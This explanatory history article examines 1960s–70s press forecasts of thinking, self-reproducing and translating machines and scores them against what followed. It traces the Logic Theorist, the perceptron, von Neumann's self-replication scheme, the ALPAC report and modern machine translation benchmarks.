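# Media forecasts of imminent human-level robots and computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and what followed

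## Computers, robots and forecasts of human-level machines around 1960

In the 1960s and 1970s, large American magazines and newspapers told readers that machines would soon think, learn, talk and build copies of themselves. Newsweek printed such a story in 1960, Life in 1961 and again in 1970, Fortune in 1964 and the Wall Street Journal in 1973. The stories drew on the young field of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that are considered intelligent when people do them. The boldest forecasts were of a human-level machine, one that can do roughly the full range of mental work an ordinary adult can.

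No human-level machine existed by the end of the 1970s. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of the field's beginnings in Communications of the ACM, reports that by the early 1970s broken promises had made military and government funders reluctant to keep paying for some of the best-known projects. Researchers later called such periods of reduced funding and interest AI winters. But a failed forecast may still have been reasonable when it was made, and judging that requires some knowledge of what machines could do around 1960.

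### Computers and robots in 1960

A large computer of 1960 filled a room, and only an organisation could afford one. The IBM 7090, first delivered at the end of 1959, was among the most powerful on the market. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories surveyed American computers in 1961 and put the price of a typical 7090 system at $2,898,000. Customers could also rent one, and Space Technology Laboratories in California reported a rate of $66,100 a month. General Electric's missile department in Philadelphia kept its 7090, which weighed 30,000 pounds, in a room 50 feet by 40. Union Carbide put one on the 36th floor of a Manhattan office building, where builders first had to lower the structural steel by a foot to make space for the cables.

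For that money a customer got 32,768 "words" of memory, each holding one number or one instruction. Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture* puts this at about 150 kilobytes, roughly what the first IBM personal computer had in 1981. At one character per byte, that is room for some 25,000 words of English, with nothing left over for a program. The speed was more impressive, averaging about 208,000 additions a second according to IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959). According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*, users handed their job to a trained operator and waited hours or days for the result.

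Such machines were already common in business and government. BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961), the overview chapter of the Army survey, counted several thousand large systems already built and put American spending on computing equipment at more than a billion dollars a year, up from ten million in 1953. Customers used the machines for bookkeeping, reservations, stock control, missile tracking and road layout. Clerks and engineers had done this mental work themselves, so a reader had some reason to wonder what would come next. But all of it was calculation or record-keeping, on data that people had first put into machine-readable form.

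Reporters often used the word "robot" for computers, but an industrial robot was a mechanical arm. The first Unimate on an assembly line started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey. According to The Henry Ford's museum record *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, it unloaded a die-casting press. The inventor George Devol described the principle in *Programmed article transfer*, the patent he filed in 1954. A drum stores a list of positions as magnetic codes. A row of coded strips marks out the arm's range of travel, and a sensor that moves with the arm reads its present position from them. The arm moves until the code under the sensor matches the code on the drum, then stops or goes on to the next position. At the end of the list, it starts again.

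To program a Unimate, a worker led the arm through the job once while the machine recorded the positions, although AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, describes workers setting switches, timers and motion controls by hand. *TransfeRobot*, a history of a rival machine, calls the method "record-playback", which fits Devol's drum better than AMT's description does. In both accounts, the arm repeated stored movements. It could not see the casting it reached for, so it would probably have failed if the part lay a few inches out of place.

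The robots that magazines liked to describe would have needed a body and senses, but the computer had no body and the robot arm could sense almost nothing. Such robots would also have needed many abilities that neither machine had.

### The first AI programs

In 1955 John McCarthy, a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College, wrote a funding proposal for a "Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence", which gave the field its name. The participants would meet the following year to try to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his three co-signers optimistically expected that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

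Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth in 1956, had already designed a program called the Logic Theorist. Early that year Simon told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." According to Communications of the ACM, they had by then only worked through the program's operation on paper. Once it ran on a computer, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Simon took this as proof that a computer could do the work of a mind, and in 1957 he made forecasts, with dates, for the whole field.

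The Logic Theorist treated a proof as a path through a branching tree. Each branch was a permitted logical step, and the program searched for a chain of steps connecting the theorem to things already known. The number of possible chains grows very fast with their length. Suppose every step offers ten choices and a machine can check 208,000 chains a second, a generous assumption since a 7090 could do only that many additions in a second. The machine would check all 10⁵ five-step chains in half a second, but it would need about 13 hours for the 10¹⁰ ten-step chains and about 150 years for the 10¹⁵ fifteen-step chains. Newell and Simon therefore gave the program rules of thumb for dropping branches that looked unpromising. The rules worked very well on textbook logic. Newell and Simon then extended the approach to other kinds of problem in a successor called the General Problem Solver, with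 disappointing results.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, took up a different ability, learning. His checkers program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score, which was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measured some feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each w set how much that feature counted. The program scored the current position directly, scored it again by looking ahead, and then adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the second. The weights improved over many games. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of machine play, a program could play better checkers than the person who wrote it. This was real learning, and it understandably impressed people, but it was narrow. Samuel had supplied the list of features, and mastering checkers did not enable the program to play chess or do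 anything beyond board games.

The Logic Theorist belongs to what people now call symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying written rules to symbols. This was the main approach of the 1960s and 1970s, though it had rivals, including the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable pattern recogniser. Symbolic AI's leaders, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Marvin Minsky, founded the three leading American centres for AI, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. A reporter looking for an expert on thinking machines was therefore likely to talk to one of them or to a colleague.

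Much of the work these centres could show was on toy problems, simplified tasks in an artificial setting, such as moving plain blocks about in an empty room. Toy problems are a reasonable way to start because they let researchers study one difficulty at a time. *Conjoined Twins* traces a series of celebrated demonstrations, starting with the Logic Theorist, that stayed in textbooks for generations although their techniques worked only in very specific situations. Visitors could not tell from a successful demonstration how widely the method would work, and often the researchers could not either.

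### "Giant brains" in the press

Newspapers were calling computers brains before there was a field called AI. When the US Army unveiled ENIAC, its new electronic calculator, in 1946, the Washington News called it an "electronic super-brain". In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think*, the first book on electronic computers for a wide audience. Berkeley held that a machine was already thinking if it handled information, moved it from part to part and controlled the order of its own operations. He told readers how to build one from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of homemade paper-tape readers. According to *We Have Never Been Digital*, in Communications of the ACM, the book also discussed lawnmowers that would steer themselves, automatic translation, machines that took dictation and an automatic cook.

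The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), by John Kobler, is a good example of the magazine coverage. The title implies that machines have overtaken its readers, and the line beneath it describes "mechanical brains" that are "human enough to play gin rummy" and even have nervous breakdowns. Kobler's text is far more sober. He wrote that the machines "merely count and measure", do only what people tell them to do, and are "not quite so bright as you". The scientists he interviewed disagreed. Howard Aiken of Harvard, who built such machines, said, "They can't think any more than a stone." Norbert Wiener of MIT drew parallels with human beings, since the machines remembered, chose and corrected their mistakes. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought people would have to either admit that thinking could be mechanical or narrow their definition of it.

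Someone who read only the title would have understood roughly the opposite of what Kobler wrote. It therefore matters whether a forecast comes from a magazine story's headline, its text or a quotation. Editors usually write the headlines, and they write them to sell the story. The assertions in the text are the reporter's, and may compress or inflate what an expert said. A quotation is the nearest thing to the expert's own view, although the reporter chose it and may have cut the qualifications around it.

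By the end of the 1950s the forecasts had become more specific. In 1958 a conference on "The Mechanization of Thought Processes" met at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and TIME's *Machines with Experience* covered it. TIME's reporter wrote that existing computers could not learn from experience, follow speech or look things up in a reference book. Minsky expected machines to acquire the creative abilities of the brain bit by bit, with the really intelligent ones coming "much later". S. Gill of Ferranti, a British computer manufacturer, said that machines able to learn would compose music and run air traffic control, and might perform surgery after watching human surgeons. TIME reported no date for either forecast. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem doubted that machines would ever be bright enough to search a mass of literature and pull out what was relevant,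 and he explained that by "ever" he meant "during the next two or three decades".

Bar-Hillel's forecast is the most useful of the three, whether or not he was right, because anyone can check it. It names a task, and its deadline falls between 1978 and 1988. Gill named tasks without a date, so a later reader can say when machines first did them but not how late the machines were. Minsky's remark, as TIME printed it, is consistent with almost any outcome.

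### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a record of six things: the exact claim, who made it, the deadline, the hedges, what existed when the deadline came, and the lag. The deadline is the date, stated or clearly implied, by which the forecast should have come true. A hedge is a word or clause that weakens the claim, such as "may" or "some scientists say". The lag is the number of years from the deadline to when the ability arrived.

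In an invented magazine story from 1960, headlined "Robots Will Do Your Ironing", the reporter writes that the ironing board is on its way out. In the fourth paragraph, an engineer says, "Within ten years we may have a machine that can iron a man's shirt." In the same invented example, the best machine of 1970 could press a flat handkerchief, and no machine ironed ordinary shirts until 1994.

| What to record | The engineer's forecast |
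|---|---|
| Exact claim | A machine can iron a man's shirt |
| Who made it | A quoted engineer |
| Deadline | 1970 |
| Hedges | "may" |
| What existed at the deadline | A machine that pressed flat handkerchiefs |
| Lag | 24 years (1994 minus 1970) |

The engineer's forecast was hedged and was off by 24 years. The headline dropped the hedge and the date, and extended the forecast from ironing one shirt to all ironing. The reporter's sentence also has no date, and it is about ironing boards, which might disappear because of new fabrics. It would be unfair to blame the engineer for the headline or the reporter's sentence.

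The forecast that "machines will think" is hard to score because people meant different things by it. By Berkeley's definition, it had come true before 1950. Simon thought a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll, which puts the date at about 1956. Aiken would have said that it had not happened and never would. Nobody can calculate a lag when the arrival date depends on the definition. Definitions also tend to change after machines meet them. *Conjoined Twins* points out that once programs could beat grandmasters, people mostly concluded that playing chess did not require intelligence.

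A claim that machines will think can be tested if it is tied to a task. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can a machine think?" with the question of whether it can successfully imitate a person in a written conversation. People can dispute whether this test captures thought, but they can run it. Turing guessed that it would take another fifty years before educated people generally accepted talk of thinking machines. Where a magazine wrote only that machines would think, the fair course is to look for a task elsewhere in the story, and to leave the claim unscored if there is none.

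If a forecaster gave a range of years, the lag is measured from the last year in the range, which favors the forecaster. If a story gives only "soon" as the timing, the forecast has no deadline and, at most, an arrival date. An ability counts as having arrived when a machine can do the task under ordinary conditions, not just in a staged demonstration on a toy problem.

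## Newsweek, 1960: robots that would reproduce themselves

Newsweek's 1960 story is the earliest of the five and the hardest to score. Web searches turn up neither the article nor a later piece that quotes it, so its issue, page, exact words, deadline and expert are all unknown, and the lag cannot be calculated. A reporter in 1960 could have come across the idea of self-reproducing robots in newspaper coverage of the perceptron, or in the theory of such machines that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s, which popular science magazines were explaining by the mid-1950s.

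### The perceptron in the press

In July 1958 the US Navy, which was paying for Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, showed it to reporters in Washington. *We've been here before* quotes the New York Times story that followed, which said the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration itself, an IBM 704 computer simulating a perceptron took in cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty tries it began to tell the two kinds apart.

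The Times also reported a claim by Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. In the version that Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes, people could build brains that were aware of their own existence and able to "reproduce themselves on an assembly line". That version lacks the words "in principle", which the Times had printed. They matter because the Navy expected such machines, whereas Rosenblatt, at least as the Times reported it, thought only that nothing ruled them out. The assembly line also suggests a factory where machines build more machines, which is less strange than a robot producing a second robot by itself.

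Rosenblatt made bold claims in print. That summer the laboratory gave a whole issue of its magazine to an article in which Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming "birth" of a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. A machine that translated speech would come one stage later, and after that there might be automatic pilots and a robot passenger to describe other worlds from a spacecraft. But the article contains nothing about walking, reproduction or consciousness. Rosenblatt ended by cautioning that the theory was in its infancy, that the basic unit had to become far cheaper, and that nobody should expect practical applications in the immediate future. He did not know whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years".

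The most famous part of the 1958 forecast came from the Navy and, apparently, from a spoken remark by Rosenblatt, rather than from his considered account of the machine.

There is no documented link between any of this and Newsweek. The perceptron is a plausible source. The laboratory showed the finished hardware to the public in June 1960, and in 1961 Life was still impressed by the machine's ability to teach itself, as *The machines are taking over* recounts. But Scientific American also ran articles on self-reproducing machines in 1955, 1956 and 1959, and naming any of these as Newsweek's source would be a guess.

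### How a perceptron learns

The hardware, the Mark I Perceptron, was small. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

In Rosenblatt's 1958 design, points on the camera connect at random to "association units". Half push the machine towards one answer, say "square", and half towards "circle". The machine gives the answer with the stronger total, and the active units on that side then gain strength faster than the others. During training the experimenter forces the right answer, so the units on the "square" side that respond to squares gain strength. A square in a new position activates many of the same units as earlier squares, so it tends to get the same answer.

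Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 percent of the time on a figure from its training and 85 percent on a new one. With unlimited training, both rates would settle at 88.7 percent, and more units would bring them closer to 100. Simulations on the 704 confirmed the main predictions.

Those results depended on a trainer. When Rosenblatt ran the same perceptron without one, it drifted towards giving the same answer to every input. The claim about a machine that needed no human training was based on a modified version, in which each unit's strength slowly decays. Rosenblatt had a theorem about that version and had started to simulate it. The laboratory planned to finish a working model within a year, which is the only firm deadline in the article.

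Rosenblatt later used a different learning rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake. This is the rule that textbooks now teach. Each input x is 1 if a photocell is lit and 0 if it is dark, and each has a weight w. The machine adds up

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and compares the total with a threshold. The sum has the same form as Samuel's score for a checkers position, except that the inputs come from a picture.

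Suppose a toy perceptron has three photocells in a row and must classify a patch of light as left or right. A patch covers two cells, so "left" is (1, 1, 0) and "right" is (0, 1, 1), with the middle cell lit both times. The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, which starts at zero, and adds up the results. It outputs "left" if the total is above zero and "right" otherwise. If it wrongly outputs "right", it adds the inputs to the weights. If it wrongly outputs "left", it subtracts them.

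| Trial | Patch | Weights before | Total | Answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | "Right", wrong | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | Right (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | "Left", wrong | 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | Left (1, 1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | "Left", correct | 1, 0, −1 |
| 4 | Right (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | "Right", correct | 1, 0, −1 |

After two mistakes, the machine answers correctly. The middle cell, which carries no information about the answer, now has a weight of zero, although nobody programmed the machine to ignore it. The weights also work on a pattern that was not in the training examples. If only the left cell is lit, the total is 1 and the answer is "left".

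Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that this rule always succeeds after a finite number of mistakes if some set of weights can sort all the training pictures correctly. Such a set often exists for simple shapes and printed letters. Popular Science describes problems such as telling an L from a T as within a perceptron's reach. That is real learning, and it was new in 1958, but it is very far from a machine that walks, talks and reproduces itself.

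### From the 1969 critique to deep learning

Some tasks can't be learned with any amount of training, because no set of weights works. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the machine must answer yes when exactly one of two photocells is lit and no otherwise. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Each cell alone must produce a yes, so a and b are both greater than t, and a + b is greater than 2t. When both cells are dark, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative, and 2t is at least as large as t. So a + b is greater than t, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both cells are lit.

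Rosenblatt's association units can handle this small case, but in *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that perceptrons have much broader limits. For example, a perceptron whose units each take input from only a few points cannot determine whether a shape is all in one piece. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the textbook account that funding for neural networks then "soon dwindled to almost nothing".

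The book probably gets too much of the blame. People already knew that extra layers of adjustable weights would remove the limits, and Rosenblatt had proposed such machines, but they lacked a good way to train them. If a machine with several layers gives a wrong answer, any of thousands of connections might be at fault, and the simple rule in the table does not identify which ones to change. Popular Science's 1989 article on neural networks also attributes the collapse partly to the perceptron's failure to meet its developers' expectations.

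The method that caught on was back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in Nature in 1986. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. Calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error E, starting from the output and working back through the layers. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

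new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight.

An early demonstration was NetTalk, a simulated network with about 300 units and more than 10,000 connections, which learned to pronounce written English. Popular Science's reporter heard a recording of it progressing from babble to recognisable words. After training on 1,000 words, it built a pronouncing dictionary of 20,000 within a week. Bell Labs taught networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 its system went into commercial check-reading machines, according to Communications of the ACM. The system read only the ten digits, and it came 38 years after Rosenblatt wrote, without giving a deadline, that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting.

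Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. By then the internet had supplied the huge collections of examples they need, and computers had become fast enough to process all that data. Researchers called the use of many-layered networks deep learning, and most of what companies now sell as AI is built on it. The Mark I had 512 adjustable weights, while GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI in 2020, had 175 billion.

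Rosenblatt therefore looks much better now than in 1975. His general approach, in which many simple units learn from examples, turned out to be right, and most of the applications in the 1958 article now exist. The Navy's list is harder to judge. Researchers do not agree on a test for consciousness, so that item cannot be scored. Better learning did very little to solve the separate problem of building machines that reproduce themselves.

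### Self-reproduction in theory

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann found the way out in the 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, sets out the scheme. The machine has a builder, a copier and a control unit, and it carries a tape that describes those three components and leaves out the tape. It then works in three steps:

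1. The control unit has the builder read the tape as instructions and make a new builder, copier and control unit.
2. The control unit has the copier duplicate the tape mark by mark, without interpreting it.
3. The control unit puts the duplicate tape into the new machine, which can now do the same.

The machine avoids the regress by using one tape in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. *Go Forth and Replicate* compares this to a construction crew that builds a new studio from a blueprint, then photocopies the blueprint and leaves the copy inside. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, and von Neumann drew the distinction several years before molecular biologists did. The scheme also allows for evolution, because the offspring will have any extra tool the tape describes, and a chance change in that part of the tape will pass to later generations.

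Von Neumann worked out the details only for an imaginary world, a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. The machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. Each square has 29 possible states, which take five bits to store, so one machine needs about a million bits and a parent with its offspring needs two million. An IBM 7090 had about 1.2 million bits of memory, barely enough for the parent alone. Nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

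Much simpler things did reproduce inside computers before then. In 1953 Nils Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, filled a row of memory squares with whole numbers that copied themselves. Under the most basic rules, a 3 put another 3 in the square three places away, and when two numbers were due to go into the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. In the year of the Newsweek story, Frederick Stahl wrote a program in which numeric creatures moved about, ate numbers and each other, and reproduced, as he recalls in *1960* (Stahl, 2013). But copying a number takes only free memory, while copying a robot takes metal, motors and wire that somebody or something has to make.

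Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, tried to make physical objects that reproduced themselves. In Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959), he conceded that people might put such a machine in the same category as perpetual motion. He and his son Roger worked "without the encumbrance of prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells". The full article, Scientific American's *Self-Reproducing Machines*, describes simple units that join into larger ones, which then make copies of themselves from loose units. The most basic model used hooked blocks of two shapes, A and B, lying in a tray. Shaking the tray did not link loose blocks, but if the Penroses first added a pair already hooked together as AB, shaking made neighbouring blocks hook up as AB too. A BA pair produced more BA pairs. The blocks were a good model of how molecules might copy themselves,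 but each copy was a pair of blocks that the Penroses had already made.

The mathematician Edward Moore made the most ambitious proposal. His *Artificial Living Plants* (1956) described a machine that would sit on a beach, take in air, sea water and sand, and run on sunlight. It would refine these materials, make wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a copy of itself. Owners would harvest the machines for a material such as magnesium, as farmers harvest cotton. If each machine made one copy a year, a single machine would become more than a billion (2³⁰) after 30 years. Moore thought countries would need international controls to keep the machines from covering the oceans.

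Moore also explained why the machines should be small or thin. A machine twice as large in every dimension contains eight times the material but catches only four times the sunlight, so it takes twice as long to copy itself.

### Why the proof gave no date

Von Neumann's argument shows that a certain arrangement of parts would copy itself if it had an ample supply of those parts, but not when anyone will build one. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* that von Neumann left out fuel and energy and gave the machine no way to repair itself. Moore, who wanted to start from sea water, thought that von Neumann had solved the main problem in logic and that the electrical and mechanical engineering could be done with enough time and money. He thought the chemistry might have to wait for new advances, and no one can reliably predict when those will come.

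Building such a machine also requires someone willing to pay for it. Moore doubted that anyone would ever build von Neumann's version, because it would be useful only as a demonstration. A reader who learned in 1960 that science had proved robots could reproduce would have been correctly informed, but would have had no grounds for expecting it to happen in 1970 or any other year.

Moore sensibly gave no date. Even a finished design that needs no chemistry can take decades to implement. The first simplified version of von Neumann's grid model ran in 1995, 38 years after he died.

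### Physical copies since 1980

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself. Rockets would deliver a "seed" factory of about 100 tons. Its robots would pave a site with melted lunar soil, dig up more soil, extract useful materials and make parts, completing a second factory in about a year. NASA published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) but never built the factory.

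In any such plan, making nearly all of the parts is much less useful than making all of them. If a 100-ton factory could produce 95 percent of its own mass, every copy would still need five tons from Earth, and a thousand copies would need 5,000 tons. The missing parts also tend to be the hardest to make, such as computer chips.

The same difficulty limits the best-known attempt on Earth. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in the mid-2000s to design a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. By 2008, one RepRap had printed the plastic parts for a second, which then began printing parts for a third. The design spread widely among hobbyists, but people still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machines.

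Other machines have assembled robots without manufacturing the parts. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University showed a robot made of four cubes that could stack loose cubes into an identical robot in a few minutes. The researchers supplied the cubes, each with its own motor and electronics. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to help assemble more robots, which is fairly close to Rosenblatt's assembly line, but it relies on human workers and outside suppliers.

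Whether self-reproducing machines have arrived therefore depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned in 1949 that with parts that are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". Penrose had a device that reproduced itself from ready-made blocks before Newsweek's story appeared, and Lipson's group had a robot that did so in 2005. But as far as is publicly known, no machine in late 2026 can gather raw materials, as Moore's would have done, and turn them into a complete working copy of itself without human help.

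## Life, 1961: computers that would soon outthink man

In the spring of 1961, Life ran a long feature by Warren R. Young called "The Machines Are Taking Over", subtitled "Computers Outdo Man at His Work — and Soon May Outthink Him". Nicholas Carr quotes the feature at length in a blog post of the same name, so readers can check Young's wording, unlike Newsweek's.

### What Young reported and what he forecast

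Much of the feature was about the present. Young listed jobs that computers had begun to take over, in factories but also in engineering, finance and business. They had even composed "passable pop songs" and "Beatnik poems". His claims about thinking, language and the future went further:

| Claim | Hedge | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will make middle management obsolete | "will tend to" | None |
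| Machines will translate Russian scientific and political writing | None quoted | None |
| Computers will completely master human language | "may well be on its way" | None |
| Computers can already "think" | The quotation marks | "Some scientists" |
| Computers are coming close to creative thinking | Scientists "greatly doubt" they will manage it | None for the claim itself |
| Machines like the perceptron would bring a "true robot" near | "If" they can really learn by themselves | "one expert" |

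None of these claims is dated or attributed to a named expert. The closest thing to a deadline for outthinking people is the word "soon" in the subtitle, which an editor probably wrote. Young also contradicted his own sources on creativity, reporting the scientists' doubts in the first half of a sentence and ending it with "they are coming close".

Two of the forecasts, about translating Russian and about middle managers, are specific enough to test. Russian translation is also the best available check on the vaguer claim about mastering language. Middle managers are a definite group, although nobody counts them very precisely.

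### The 1954 translation demonstration

The forecast about Russian was not new. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes a small system with six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The organisers had chosen just over sixty sentences, mostly about chemistry, to suit the rules.

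The program did a little more than swap each word for another. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and a code in its dictionary entry made the program check the word's ending. The ending *-a* had a code for the second meaning, so *ugla* became "angle", while *uglya* became "coal". The ending *-a* also stood for "of", and another rule moved "of" in front of the noun, so "angle of" became "of angle".

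Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation "may well be an accomplished fact" in important areas of several languages. The longer of his two estimates ended in 1959, two years before Young wrote.

The New York Herald Tribune reported that the machine would eventually handle "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework." The sentence is difficult because a program that relies on nearby words might misread "apron" as a cooking apron because of "housework."

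Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the doubters at the 1958 conference on mechanised thought, gave a simpler example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, he included the sentence "The box was in the pen." *Five Generations of MT* calls it the best-known example in the history of machine translation. The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. But the word's form and the grammar are the same for both senses. The neighbouring words don't settle it either, since "the pen was in the box" has the same words and is probably about a writing pen. Human readers choose the right sense because they know how big these things are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine that much knowledge of the world.

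### The ALPAC report

The US Air Force already had a form of the "robotic translation" that Life forecast. It had installed a Russian translation machine in 1959, and by the summer of 1964 an improved version was processing about 100,000 words a day, though it was unclear whether the output was useful.

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for most of the research on machine translation, and in 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translation or editing. The committee concluded that nobody had translated general scientific writing by machine to that standard, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

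The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system often printed several possible meanings for a word, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow". The Air Force's system translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words can mean either. The committee pointed out that the sentences from 1954 had been more readable than these.

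It also cited an American Institutes for Research study of how well people read Russian documents in different translations. The table compares readers of machine output with readers of an ordinary human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, after human editing | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
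| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, after human editing | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Raw machine output was useful, and editing made it considerably more accurate, but the editing used up the savings. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for outside translators, and an average document took 109 days to get through the machine system. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that ALPAC judged better. That service used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in a typical month, and the committee saw no shortage of translators that machines needed to fill.

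ALPAC left open the possibility of machine translation. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would know enough to achieve it. The committee wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science and to pay for practical aids to human translators. In a West German military experiment, translators using ordinary reference books took 66 percent longer, on average, than those using a glossary made for the text.

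In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) agrees that the translations were poor but finds several faults in the report. The committee compared general systems, two of them still prototypes, with a demonstration built for a few chosen sentences. It considered only the US government's need for Russian and ignored business. Its figure of $20 million for ten years of research was probably too high, and the true sum may have been $12–13 million.

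The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) found in Science that only a few US institutions were still working on machine translation and remarked, "The bloom is now off the rose." ALPAC did not cause every closure, though. Hutchins points out that Georgetown's project had received no money after 1963, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas lasted into the 1970s. Machine translation had in effect entered an AI winter several years before the rest of the field.

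### Statistical and neural translation

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM stopped trying to write rules and had a computer learn from documents that people had already translated. They started with French and English, but the method is the same for Russian. Given a Russian sentence R, the program looks for the English sentence E with the largest value of

P(E) × P(R | E)

P(E) is the probability of the sentence appearing in English, which the program estimates from a large collection of English text. P(R | E) is the probability of the Russian sentence given the English one, which it estimates from the translated documents. Suppose that, for the Air Force's phrase about cells, "cages of different fabrics" and "cells of different tissues" match the Russian equally well, but the second is a thousand times as common in English. The second then scores a thousand times as high, so the program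 chooses it without anyone having written a rule about biology.

This was a great improvement, but the early statistical programs mostly judged English by short runs of words. "In the pen" is ordinary English whichever meaning of "pen" is intended, so Bar-Hillel's sentence remained hard.

Neural translation, which researchers developed in the mid-2010s, processes the whole sentence. The network represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, then produces the translation piece by piece. Google began moving its public translation service to this method in 2016. Large language models, which came next, can use a whole document as context, and their training text contains much ordinary knowledge about boxes, pens and children.

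The best measurements come from WMT, an annual conference where many systems translate the same texts. In some of its tests, annotators mark the errors in the machine translations and in one by a human. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results and reports that in 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine translation beat the human one in all three pairs: English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese.

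That doesn't mean machines had overtaken the best human translators, because the human translations varied a lot in quality. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. The human Chinese-to-English translation had already come twelfth out of sixteen in 2023. But researchers had been using these translations as the standard of correctness, so beating them is a high bar compared with anything ALPAC saw.

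The organisers have responded by looking for harder texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The next year's report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". According to *North Small Translate* (2026), the top systems have mostly "solved" one older test, from English into 55 languages and dialects, and the 2026 test is significantly harder.

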